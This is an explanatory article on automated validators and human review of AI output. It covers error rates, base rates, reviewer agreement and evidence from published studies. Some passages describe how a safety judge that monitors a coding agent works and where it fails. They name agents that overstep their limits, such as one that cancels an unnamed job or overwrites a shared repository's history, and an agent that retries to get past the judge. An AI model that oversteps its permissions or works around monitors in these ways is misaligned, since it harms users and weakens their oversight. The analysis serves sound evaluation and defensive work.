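# Human review and automated validators for AI-generated content: false acceptances, false rejections and accountability for the verdict

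## Automated validators, their verdicts and the two ways of being wrong

In automated validation, software decides whether an organisation may use something an AI system has produced. For example, a company's language model drafts a reply to a customer, or a coding assistant proposes to delete a file, and a separate check accepts or rejects the result, usually within seconds and without a person checking it. The generator is the AI system that produces the text, code or action. The validator is any automated check that accepts or rejects the generator's output, from a one-line pattern match to a second large AI model, and its decision on a single output is a verdict. An output is fit if it should be accepted under the standard in force, and unfit if it should not. People often disagree about which outputs are fit, but the two errors, accepting an unfit output and rejecting a fit one, can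 be defined once a standard exists. Detecting whether a person or an AI wrote a text is a different task, because authorship doesn't determine whether the text is fit.

Organisations use validators mostly because of volume. If a support desk's generator writes 10,000 replies a day, reading them all at two minutes each would occupy about forty people full time. A validator can check them all for very little money, but it makes mistakes.

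### What an acceptance establishes

The simplest validators check form. A schema is a machine-readable description of which fields the data must have, their types and their permitted values. Some AI companies build the check into generation, so that the model's output almost always fits the schema. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to one such feature, warns that the results "can still contain mistakes". For example, a schema can require the quantity in an order to be a whole number, but it cannot check whether the customer asked for that quantity.

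Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested how often output that satisfies a schema is still wrong. Li wrote 300 restaurant orders against a seven-item menu, each with a hand-coded correct answer, and had four open models turn them into orders that software could execute. With the schema enforced, every order from all four models passed it, but the strongest model got only 81.3% of the orders exactly right and the weakest 2%. The schema therefore accepted every wrong order. One model turned "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado" into two bowls with avocado, and accepted cheese sauce on the fries of a customer who had ruled out dairy. The menu is tiny and stronger models exist, so the percentages don't predict accuracy in a real restaurant, but the schema would still miss errors like the extra avocado however much the models improved.

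Business rules check more, such as whether an item is on the menu or whether a refund exceeds the value of the order. AWS's *Guardrails* describes a rule that finds e-mail addresses in a bot's responses by matching a text pattern, so that the system can mask them. An output that passes such a rule meets the listed conditions but may fail others that nobody thought to list.

The same gap appears when models extract data from documents. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and found near-perfect compliance with schemas, but the best model got only 83.0% of individual values exactly right on ordinary text. In one case, a model returned "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist", an error no schema could detect. The scoring is strict (it counts "United States" as wrong where the answer is "American"),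 so some of the other 17% would be good enough for most purposes. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) repeats a sensible recommendation from earlier work, which is to report wrong answers that satisfy the schema separately from the share of answers that are valid in form.

A validator for code can run the program against tests. Passing shows that the program gave the expected results in the cases those tests cover. The research group METR studied what this leaves out in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that grades AI-written patches by running tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches as they would any contribution, and would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. That figure already allows for the maintainers' considerable inconsistency,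 as they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged. Their objections to the AI-written patches included poor style, failure to fix the issue, and breaking something else. The AI agents that wrote the patches dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they can do.

Tests also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a harder benchmark called SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require implementation details that the task description never mentioned, so they reject working code. Others barely exercise the requested feature and pass incomplete fixes. An earlier OpenAI audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, found that at least 59.4% of the problems it examined had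 tests that reject correct solutions. The auditors had picked problems that models often failed, which are more likely to have such tests, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort texts into categories such as violence or social bias. Examples include Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two families of safety classifiers that *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares. A classifier typically computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Some products let the customer choose the filter's sensitivity, as IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes. An acceptance means that the score fell on the safe side of the threshold because the text looked more like the examples labellers had passed than the ones they had flagged. A safety classifier will accept a courteous reply that quotes the wrong refund period, because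 it was not trained to check refund periods.

An AI model can also serve as a judge, writing a verdict based on instructions, the output and some context. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Schemas and tests cannot check such feedback because the task has no fixed list of right answers. An acceptance from a judge establishes only that a particular model, given a particular prompt and context, answered "valid". About 9.7% of the judgments in the study were missing or unusable, mostly because the judge's response did not fit the expected format, so anyone who deploys a judge has to decide what happens to an output that gets no verdict.

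A judge's verdicts depend heavily on what it is given to read. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that decides whether a coding agent (a model that runs commands on a user's computer) may carry out its next action. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to accept an action. They also remove the content of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. In most of the wrong acceptances that Anthropic examined, the judge had correctly identified the danger but mistook a loose remark for permission. For instance, it took "Clean up the PR" as permission for the agent to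 overwrite the history of a shared code repository.

Proof checkers give the firmest acceptances of any automated validator. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small core program called the kernel verifies that a proof establishes a formally stated theorem from given definitions and axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with those that may be actively misleading, and recommends a stricter procedure for them. A trusted person writes the theorem statement in a separate file, and a tool then confirms that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, that several independently written kernels accept the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Acceptance still rests on a few assumptions, including that Lean's logic is sound and that no single bug affects all the kernels. The assumption most likely to fail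 in practice is that the person has formalized the theorem correctly, because Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". A rejection is much less conclusive, since a theorem may be true even if a particular proof of it fails.

A schema or proof checker is almost never wrong, but it can only test criteria that somebody has written down exactly. A judge can be used to assess what the organisation actually cares about, such as whether a reply helps the customer, but its verdict can be wrong. A support desk can't use a proof checker for this because nobody has a formal statement of what a good reply is.

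### Where the check sits and what a rejection sets off

Suppose a support agent cancels an order and then writes the customer a confirmation. A validator that reads the confirmation can stop the message, but the order has already been cancelled. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, written for developers who build agents with its toolkit, distinguishes checks on the user's request, checks on the final output, and checks around each call to a tool, such as the function that cancels orders. In that toolkit, an output check runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

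The timing of the verdict also matters for plain text. Examples from OpenAI's Guardrails library include a slow mode that validates the whole output before showing it and a fast mode that streams the text while the checks run. In the fast mode, a customer may read part of an unfit reply before the verdict arrives.

Many actions never reach a validator. In Anthropic's system, actions that only read files pass automatically, and so do edits inside the user's own project, which version control can undo. The judge reviews the rest. When an agent has delegated work to a second agent, the judge also reviews everything the second agent did before its results are returned. If it finds a problem, it attaches a warning but still lets the results through.

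The simplest response to a rejection is to remove the output. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes actions that include blocking the content and replacing it with a standard message, and masking the offending part. Guardrails AI's *Validator on fail actions* adds a retry, in which the company's validation library sends the generator an error message and asks again, up to a limit that the developer sets. The library can also repair the text itself, though its own example turns "damn you!" into "you!", which removes the profanity but leaves the text meaningless. Guardrails AI's *Error remediation* explains that the library records the failure before it takes any action.

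A rejection can also go to a person. When Anthropic's judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user; if no user is present, it ends the session. Wrong rejections do little harm under this arrangement, since most require only a single retry. However, an agent that keeps trying to do something dangerous also gets several attempts to get past the judge before the system alerts anyone.

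People are involved at two points, approval and audit. In approval, a person decides on an output before it takes effect. In OpenAI's toolkit, when an agent calls a tool that the developer has marked as needing approval, the system saves the state of the work and waits for someone to approve or reject the call before resuming. In an audit, a person later examines recorded outputs and verdicts. An audit cannot recall a reply that has already been sent, but it can cover outputs that nobody had time to approve and reveal errors in both acceptances and rejections.

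Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, and gives fatigue as the reason for automating the decision. The percentage alone does not show carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would also accept 93% of the requests if 93% were harmless. Assessing the users' approvals or a validator's verdicts requires knowing which actions were dangerous.

### False acceptance and false rejection

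A validator can be wrong in two ways. A false acceptance lets an unfit output through. A false rejection stops a fit one. Suppose that 5% of the support desk's 10,000 daily replies are unfit, and that the validator accepts 20% of the unfit replies and rejects 1% of the fit ones. (These figures are invented, chosen for easy arithmetic.) A day's verdicts then look like this:

| | Validator accepts | Validator rejects | Total |
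|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is fit | 9,405 (correct acceptance) | 95 (false rejection) | 9,500 |
| Reply is unfit | 100 (false acceptance) | 400 (correct rejection) | 500 |
| Total | 9,505 | 495 | 10,000 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of unfit outputs that the validator accepts, here 100 of 500, or 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of fit outputs that it rejects, 95 of 9,500, or 1%. Both are calculated along the rows of the table. The desk's manager is more likely to ask how often the validator's verdicts are right, which the columns show. Of the 495 rejections, 400 (81%) are right, and of the 9,505 acceptances, 100 (1.05%) are wrong. A vendor and a critic can therefore quote different true figures for the same 100 bad replies, which are 20% of the unfit outputs but about 1% of the acceptances.

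Research papers mostly use the terms "false positive" and "false negative". Whether a false positive is a false acceptance or a false rejection depends on what the author counts as positive. Someone looking for danger counts danger as positive, while someone grading answers counts a correct answer as positive.

| Source | "False positive" | "False negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | harmless action blocked (false rejection) | dangerous action let through (false acceptance) |
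| Jain and colleagues | invalid feedback accepted (false acceptance) | valid feedback rejected (false rejection) |
| METR | patch passes the tests, maintainers would refuse it (false acceptance) | patch fails the tests, maintainers would merge it (false rejection) |

The meaning of "sensitivity" reverses in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of correct answers that a judge accepts. In a paper on safety filters, it would normally mean the share of harmful texts that the filter catches. False positive rates also differ in their denominators. METR discusses its rate in terms of the share of test-passing patches that maintainers would merge, so its denominator is a column of the table. The denominator of Anthropic's rate is a row.

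A low rate for one type of error means little without the rate for the other. *Poly-Guard* lists a classifier with a false positive rate of zero in all twelve risk categories of one of its legal test sets, but a filter that never flagged anything would also have a rate of zero.

### The same validator at a different base rate

The base rate is the share of outputs that are unfit before any check. Suppose the company installs a better generator and the base rate drops from 5% to 0.2%, while the validator's two error rates stay the same. Then 20 replies a day are unfit, of which the validator stops 16 and releases 4. It also stops 1% of the 9,980 fit replies, or about 100. Of its roughly 116 rejections, only 16 (14%) are correct.

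Staff who work through the rejected replies would find that only about one rejection in seven is now correct, down from about four in five. They might well conclude that the validator had broken, although it has not changed. It rejects 80% of unfit replies and 1% of fit ones, so a rejection multiplies the odds that a reply is unfit by 80. At the old base rate, a rejection raised those odds from 1:19 to 80:19. At the new one, it raises them from 1:499 to 80:499, so a rejected reply is still much more likely to be fit than unfit.

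Lee and colleagues point out that a judge's behaviour on correct and incorrect answers can stay constant across datasets while the meaning of its verdicts changes. The assumption of constant behaviour may fail here. A better generator probably stops making crude mistakes first, and the validator may accept more than 20% of the subtle ones that remain.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when unfit outputs are rare. At the base rate of 0.2%, the validator is right on just under 99% of replies, while a rule that accepts everything is right on 99.8%. With the validator's error rates, accepting everything is more accurate whenever fewer than about 1.2% of replies are unfit. Jain and colleagues found that most of their judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, and that high overall accuracy hid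 this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 90.7% of the time, less often than one that accepted everything.

The acceptance rate is no better a guide. In the original example 95% of the replies are fit and the validator accepts 95.05%. A manager who compared the two numbers would see a near-perfect match, when 195 verdicts are wrong and the two errors happen to cancel. Lee and colleagues give the relation behind this. In the terms used here, with b for the base rate:

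share accepted = (1 − b) × (1 − false rejection rate) + b × false acceptance rate

For any validator that makes both false acceptances and false rejections, there is one base rate of unfit outputs at which the share accepted equals the share that is fit. The acceptance rate overstates the share that is fit when the base rate is higher than this and understates it when the base rate is lower. The support desk's base rate is almost exactly the one at which the two shares are equal.

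### When to reject

Accuracy counts both errors as equally bad, and they seldom are. Let c_FA be the cost of a false acceptance and c_FR the cost of a false rejection, both measured against what a correct verdict on the same output would have cost. Suppose the evidence gives an output a probability p of being unfit. Accepting it has an expected cost of p × c_FA, because the harm arises only if it is unfit. Rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FR. Rejecting is cheaper when

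(1 − p) × c_FR < p × c_FA

and rearranging gives the rule: reject when

p > c_FR / (c_FR + c_FA)

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is one half. If stopping a fit reply costs the desk €2 in staff time and releasing an unfit one costs €18 in complaints and corrections, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 18), or 10%. A reply with a 12% chance of being unfit should be stopped, even though it is probably fit, because accepting it costs €2.16 on average and rejecting it costs €1.76. A reply with an 8% chance should be released, because accepting it costs €1.44 on average and rejecting it costs €1.84.

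By this rule, the validator is worth keeping, even though it is less accurate than accepting everything and most of the replies it rejects are good. At the base rate of 0.2%, accepting everything releases 20 unfit replies a day, at a cost of €360. The validator's 4 false acceptances and 100 false rejections cost about €272 a day.

The threshold also helps determine when a person should approve the output. Suppose an unfit reply costs €98 instead of €18, perhaps because the replies concern medication. The threshold then falls to 2%. Since 5% of the replies are unfit, a reply about which nothing else is known already exceeds the threshold, and the desk should send none without a check. For actions that nobody can reverse, the threshold can be far smaller. If a wrong deletion costs €50,000 and a needless block costs five cents for a retry, the validator should block when the probability that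 the deletion is wrong exceeds one in a million. No existing validator estimates probabilities that finely, so following the rule amounts to asking a person every time. Anthropic likewise says that its judge is no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

The derivation assumes that p is a real probability, meaning that about one in ten of the outputs given 10% turn out unfit. Many validators give only a yes or no, or a score on their own scale, and someone has to check outputs by hand to learn what probability a score corresponds to. The costs are guesses too, though often better ones than people fear. A desk that can't say whether a bad reply costs €15 or €25 can still be sure that the threshold is nearer 10% than 50%.

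### Strictness and discrimination

Lowering the threshold makes a validator stricter. It rejects more of everything, so false acceptances fall and false rejections rise. Discrimination is the ability to tell fit outputs from unfit ones, and no setting of the threshold improves it. Here is the support desk's validator at four invented settings, with 5% of replies unfit and errors costing €18 and €2 as before:

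| Setting | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Unfit replies released | Fit replies stopped | Wrong verdicts | Cost of errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 35% | 0.2% | 175 | 19 | 194 | €3,188 |
| As above | 20% | 1% | 100 | 95 | 195 | €1,990 |
| Stricter | 10% | 4% | 50 | 380 | 430 | €1,660 |
| Strictest | 5% | 12% | 25 | 1,140 | 1,165 | €2,730 |

The validator in the running example is slightly too lenient for these costs. The stricter setting is cheaper even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes, while the more lenient setting makes one mistake fewer than the original and costs €1,198 more a day. Moving between these rows reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, whereas a validator with better discrimination could reduce one without increasing the other. If it released only 50 unfit replies and still stopped just 95 fit ones, the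 cost would fall to €1,090.

Anthropic's published figures show this trade-off in a working system. A fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees and let through 6.6% of a set of real dangerous ones. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the first flags. It can release those actions but can't block any others, so the two stages together are more lenient than the first alone. Combined, they wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and let through 17% of the dangerous ones.

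A rough measure of discrimination is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which Lee and colleagues' formulas also include, written as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect validator and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to fitness, such as Li's schema, which accepted every order, right or wrong. It is 0.85 for Anthropic's first stage and 0.83 for the full system, but with only 52 dangerous actions in the test set, that difference is noise. Although the second stage adds reasoning, it seems mainly to have shifted the threshold between accepting and rejecting actions.

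Whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on the base rate of dangerous actions, and Anthropic gives neither. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. The full system is then the better choice if letting a dangerous action through does less than about 780 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That is easily true for a programmer experimenting on a laptop, but it may well be false for someone whose agent has access to a production database.

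The gauge shifts a little with the threshold, and it weighs the two errors equally, so it cannot be used to choose a setting. It can show when a validator that looks worse is better at telling valid content from invalid. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested. It rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, and accepted the smallest share of the valid, 83.8%. It scores 0.37 on the gauge, against 0.21 for a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback, so strictness does not explain the whole difference. Yet because only 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, Gemini's accuracy is about 82%, roughly ten points below that of a judge that never rejected anything.

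## What counts as a correct verdict

So far we have discussed error rates as if we knew which outputs are fit. In practice, evaluators compare each verdict with a reference label, which is a judgment, usually a person's, of what the verdict should have been. They log any mismatch as the validator's error, even in cases where the validator was right and the label was wrong.

### Three faults behind the same log entry

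Suppose a log shows that a validator accepted an output that a reviewer labelled unfit. The validator may have misapplied the standard. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which language models were given access policies and asked whether to allow particular requests. In one case, Bob wants to view a root folder. He owns a document inside it, but under the policy this gives him no access to the folder. The most accurate model tested on these policies allowed the request anyway. Software can evaluate the policy mechanically, and the policy denies the request, so the standard and the label are both sound.

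The standard may be badly written. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which practitioners built checks for a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. One instruction was "Do not extract hashtags as entities". Given a tweet with #Nike, one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the hash sign. Both got the same check, which looked for the # character. If the model answers "Nike", the check accepts it, which is correct for the second participant but a false acceptance for the first. No validator could satisfy both.

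The label may also be wrong. Another participant in that study twice marked an output as bad while believing it was good, to be consistent with earlier grades. If a validator accepted those outputs, its verdicts would count as false acceptances even though they matched the participant's actual opinion.

When a validator's verdict conflicts with the label, an organisation can look for the fault by giving the output and the written standard to several careful people without showing them the verdict or the label. If they all agree with the label, the validator is probably wrong. If they all agree with the validator, the label is probably wrong, and adjusting the validator to match it would make the validator worse. If they split, and each side has a plausible reading of the rule, someone needs to rewrite the rule.

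Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, looked for wrong official answers in cybersecurity benchmarks by selecting questions where most models disagreed with the official answer. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these questions and found the official answer wrong in 238 (24%) and right in 653. Because the questions were selected for disagreement, the 24% is not an error rate for the benchmarks. Even so, the official answer was right far more often than the majority of models, so disagreement is a good reason to recheck an official answer but usually not enough to overturn it.

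A validator can also match the label without applying the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test that reversed the criterion but kept the conversation and answer the same. A judge that applied the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and LLaMA in 32.2%. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been true opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

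### Criteria drift

The hashtag rule seemed clear to people until they saw how the model applied it. Shankar and colleagues named this problem criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they change those criteria as they grade.

They found it while testing EvalGen, an interface that helps developers build validators. EvalGen asks a language model to suggest criteria for a given prompt, and the user can edit or delete them or add others. The model then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an AI judge, while the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks, weighing the share of bad outputs it catches against the share of good ones it wrongly fails. A report card then shows the user how well the chosen checks agree with the marks.

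The researchers recruited nine engineers, scientists, executives and consultants on Twitter, all with experience of building on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen and a set of 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for instance, began by failing any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they required only most of the entries to be proper nouns. Grading before writing any criteria helped, and one participant who did this found rules that were missing from the prompt. But those who graded first still revised their criteria later, and some participants went back to change earlier grades.

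Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. They argue that even if another hour might have let the participants settle their criteria, a new model or prompt could change them again, because the participants were adapting them to what this particular model produced. They compare this to a court, which never finishes settling its criteria because new cases keep arriving.

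This is a convincing argument that a list of criteria will be incomplete, but it is less clear that every change is an improvement. Adding a criterion after meeting an unforeseen failure is ordinary learning. Relaxing "all" to "most" could mean that the participant never wanted the strict rule, or that they had got used to the model's mistakes, and the study can't show which.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared criteria written before and after seeing outputs, in nutrition and mathematics teaching. They also found drift, with experts, lay users and language models all converging on features that happened to be in the output. They warn that models in particular may fit their criteria to a flawed answer. But the experts often wrote their fact-based criteria from the prompt alone. A dietitian doesn't need to see a bad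 meal plan to know that a plan must suit the patient's disease. It seems sensible to write such requirements down before seeing any outputs, and to demand a stronger reason for relaxing them than for adding to them.

A team can handle criteria drift by numbering each version of the standard, recording the version used for every verdict, and regrading old outputs when the standard changes. Shankar and colleagues suggest regrading, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme. Suppose the support desk decides in March that every reply about returns must mention the 14-day limit. A February reply that doesn't mention it was fit under the old version but is unfit under the new one. The desk may want to write to the customer again, but it has no reason to count the February acceptance as a validator error.

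Versioning gives each verdict a definite standard, though it doesn't show that the standard is good. Versioning also has to cover the validator. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a pipeline that replaced one judge model with its successor but kept the same instructions and threshold. Of the proposals in the top 30%, 59% changed, and the new judge gave 93% of all proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) recommends fixing the judge's version and regularly rescoring the same set of examples. In that study, rescoring just 20 essays detected four of the five shifts. But one model became unavailable to the researchers midway through, so an organisation that rents its judge may be unable to rerun an old verdict.

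A human reviewer can't be kept at a fixed version the way software can. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of their ratings was only 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. A researcher's rating had to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before the change clearly exceeded measurement noise. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, and the importance researchers gave to qualities such as originality stayed stable. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence for noise than for drift, so a reviewer may reverse a label without any change in the criteria.

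### When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers who label the same outputs will agree on some of them by luck, especially if both call nearly everything fit. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of outputs on which the raters agree, and P_e is the share expected if each had assigned the same number of each label at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

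Suppose reviewers A and B label the same 100 replies. Both call 80 fit and both call 5 unfit. A alone calls another 10 fit, and B alone calls the remaining 5 fit. They agree on 85 replies, so P_o is 0.85. A calls 90 fit and B calls 85 fit, so by chance they would both say fit 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time and both say unfit 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time. P_e is the sum, 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32.

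These counts come from Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, who compare them with other cases:

| Both say fit | Only A says fit | Only B says fit | Both say unfit | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Matching share of "unfit" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 | 86% |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 | 40% |
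| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 | 0% |

The first two pairs of reviewers agree equally often, but kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.32 because unfit outputs are rarer in the second case. Chance alone would produce 78% agreement there, so the reviewers can exceed it by at most 22 percentage points, and a few disagreements remove most of that margin.

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and researchers often treat the low kappa as an artefact. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which compares an AI judge with human annotators on violations by coding agents, reports a kappa of 0.85 for one category but about zero for two rare ones, and attributes most of the difference to their rarity. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time on one question,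 but kappa was only 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend another statistic, AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when one category dominates. AC1 for the same question was 0.88.

For a validator, though, the low kappa can be a useful warning. The reviewers in the last row of the table never agreed that a reply was unfit, yet their AC1 is 0.89. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of exactly 0 where one annotator gave every item the same label. The formula guarantees this result, which is fair because someone who accepted everything without reading it would produce the same labels. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) treats a kappa of 0.29 as less misleading than the 95.1% raw agreement, since chance alone would give 93.0%. The simplest solution is to report agreement on unfit outputs separately, as in the last column, along with the counts. All of these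 statistics are very uncertain when there are only a handful of unfit outputs.

Adjudication turns disagreements into a single reference label, either through discussion or by giving the case to another expert. Jing and colleagues had three security experts independently label 200 cases as permitted or forbidden. All three agreed on 186 cases, and their multi-rater kappa was 0.91. After discussing the other 14, they overturned the majority's label in three. If the discussion got those three right, a simple vote would have left them wrong.

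Adjudication of this kind misses errors that all the reviewers share, because they discuss only the cases they disagree on. It can also hide a fault in the standard. In one of Jing and colleagues' cases, an approval for marketing remains active after somebody withdraws a separate approval for an audit. The experts settled on "permitted", but under a stricter reading the case is undecided, because the surviving approval doesn't restate who issued it. The researchers recorded both readings. A reviewer who picks one reading is in effect making a new rule, so an organisation in this position should send the case to whoever writes the rules.

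### How reviewer error shifts the estimate

Even after adjudication, some labels will be wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a formula for the effect. Let θ be the true share of fit outputs, s the share of fit outputs that reviewers label fit, and a the share of unfit outputs that they label fit. The share that reviewers label fit is then

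r = s·θ + a·(1 − θ)

This is the earlier formula for a validator's acceptance rate, applied to the reviewer. Suppose 95% of the support desk's replies are fit, and its reviewers recognise 97% of the fit replies but wrongly pass 20% of the unfit ones. The share of replies they pass is then r = 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.9315. The reviewers therefore report that 6.85% of replies are unfit, when 5% actually are.

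The distortion is far worse when unfit replies are rare. If only 0.2% are unfit, the same reviewers label about 3.2% unfit, nearly sixteen times the true share. Almost all of the replies they label unfit are good.

Label errors also make validators look worse than they are. If 5% of replies are unfit, as in the original example, the reviewers would correctly label 400 of a day's 10,000 replies unfit and wrongly label another 285 unfit. A perfect validator would accept those 285, so its measured false acceptance rate would be 285 / 685, or 42%.

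If the desk knows s and a, it can solve the formula for the true share:

θ = (r − a) / (s − a)

With r = 0.9315, this gives 0.7315 / 0.77 = 0.95, as it should. But when unfit outputs are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in s. At the base rate of 0.2%, a desk that believed s to be 0.98 instead of 0.97 would estimate that 1.5% of replies were unfit. If it believed s to be 0.96, it would estimate that 101% were fit. Choi and colleagues point out that s and a must come from adjudicated examples, and that labelling additional ordinary outputs does not reduce the uncertainty in them. With one label per output and no knowledge of the reviewers' reliability, the desk generally cannot determine the true share.

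### The same action, permitted and forbidden

Unlike the outputs discussed so far, an agent's action often can't be labeled just by reading it. The same command to issue a $75 refund may be fit if the employee who requested it has authority to approve refunds of up to $100, but unfit if a manager revoked that authority an hour earlier.

Jing and colleagues built a test from 50 scenarios. Each keeps the operation and the policy fixed and changes only the evidence of permission, so that two versions are permitted and two forbidden. A validator that always accepts or always rejects is therefore right half the time. A safety classifier did little better. It let through all 80 permitted operations it was tested on and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones, because the content of an operation such as a refund doesn't show whether the person asking for it is allowed to have it.

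Software may accept a model's output without checking everything it should. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Codewhale, a coding agent that runs a model's reply as a program if it contains code marked in a certain way. Codewhale checks that the code is there, but not that anyone approved running it. Source code shows only the checks that exist, so to find missing ones in 40 agent systems, Weng and colleagues had AI agents work out, without seeing the code, what each call to a model should guarantee. Human reviewers checked the results. Of the places where the systems call a model, 82% had checks before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every expected requirement. The 5.3% figure depends on the researchers' view of what the systems ought to check, which the systems' developers might dispute.

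An action may be blocked without any judgment about whether it was permitted. In one of Jing and colleagues' runs, a small model had to give a structured review of each request, and none of the 80 forbidden operations went ahead. The model correctly rejected only 22 of them. The other 58 stopped because software could not read its reply, and the same problem was one reason that only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went through. A log that records every blocked operation as a rejection would count these formatting failures as the model's decisions.

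For actions like these, the reference label has to be based on both the action and the permissions in force at the time. If a manager grants refund authority on Monday and revokes it on Tuesday, an auditor who sees only Friday's permissions will label Monday's refund unauthorised and count the validator's correct approval as a false acceptance.

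## Measured error rates of automated validators

Measured false acceptance rates for automated validators range from zero to more than 80%. Validators differ in quality, but much of this spread comes from which outputs researchers tested them on and what they counted as wrong.

### AI judges and feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues studied whether AI judges could replace people in deciding which language model gives students the best feedback. The judges read a programming exercise, a student's faulty program, the test results, a model's corrected version and the model's comments on the student's mistakes, then marked each comment valid or invalid. Human experts marked 5,973 comments from six of the models and found 453 invalid because the advice was wrong or referred to code the student hadn't written.

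As noted earlier, most judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but under 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy was still high because so few comments were invalid. Suppose a judge with a false rejection rate of 4% and a false acceptance rate of 75% screened all 5,973 comments. The share of invalid comments would fall only from 7.6% of the full set to 6.0% of those accepted, and two out of three rejected comments would be valid.

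Such a judge also understates differences between models. The experts found 86.5% of GPT-4's comments valid and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's, a gap of almost nine points. The judge would accept 93.2% and 95.0%, a gap of less than two. It accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, so its acceptance rates show only about a fifth of any real difference. The largest error by a single judge, however, was an underestimate, which put the valid share of one model's comments at 75.2% when it was 92.8%.

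As a remedy, Jain and colleagues first took a majority vote of 14 judges, counting a comment as valid if at least 8 accepted it. They scored each method by its largest error in estimating the percentage of a model's comments that were valid. Majority voting was off by up to 14.8 percentage points, largely because many verdicts were missing. After the researchers recovered some of these, for example by reading "incorrect" as "invalid", the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

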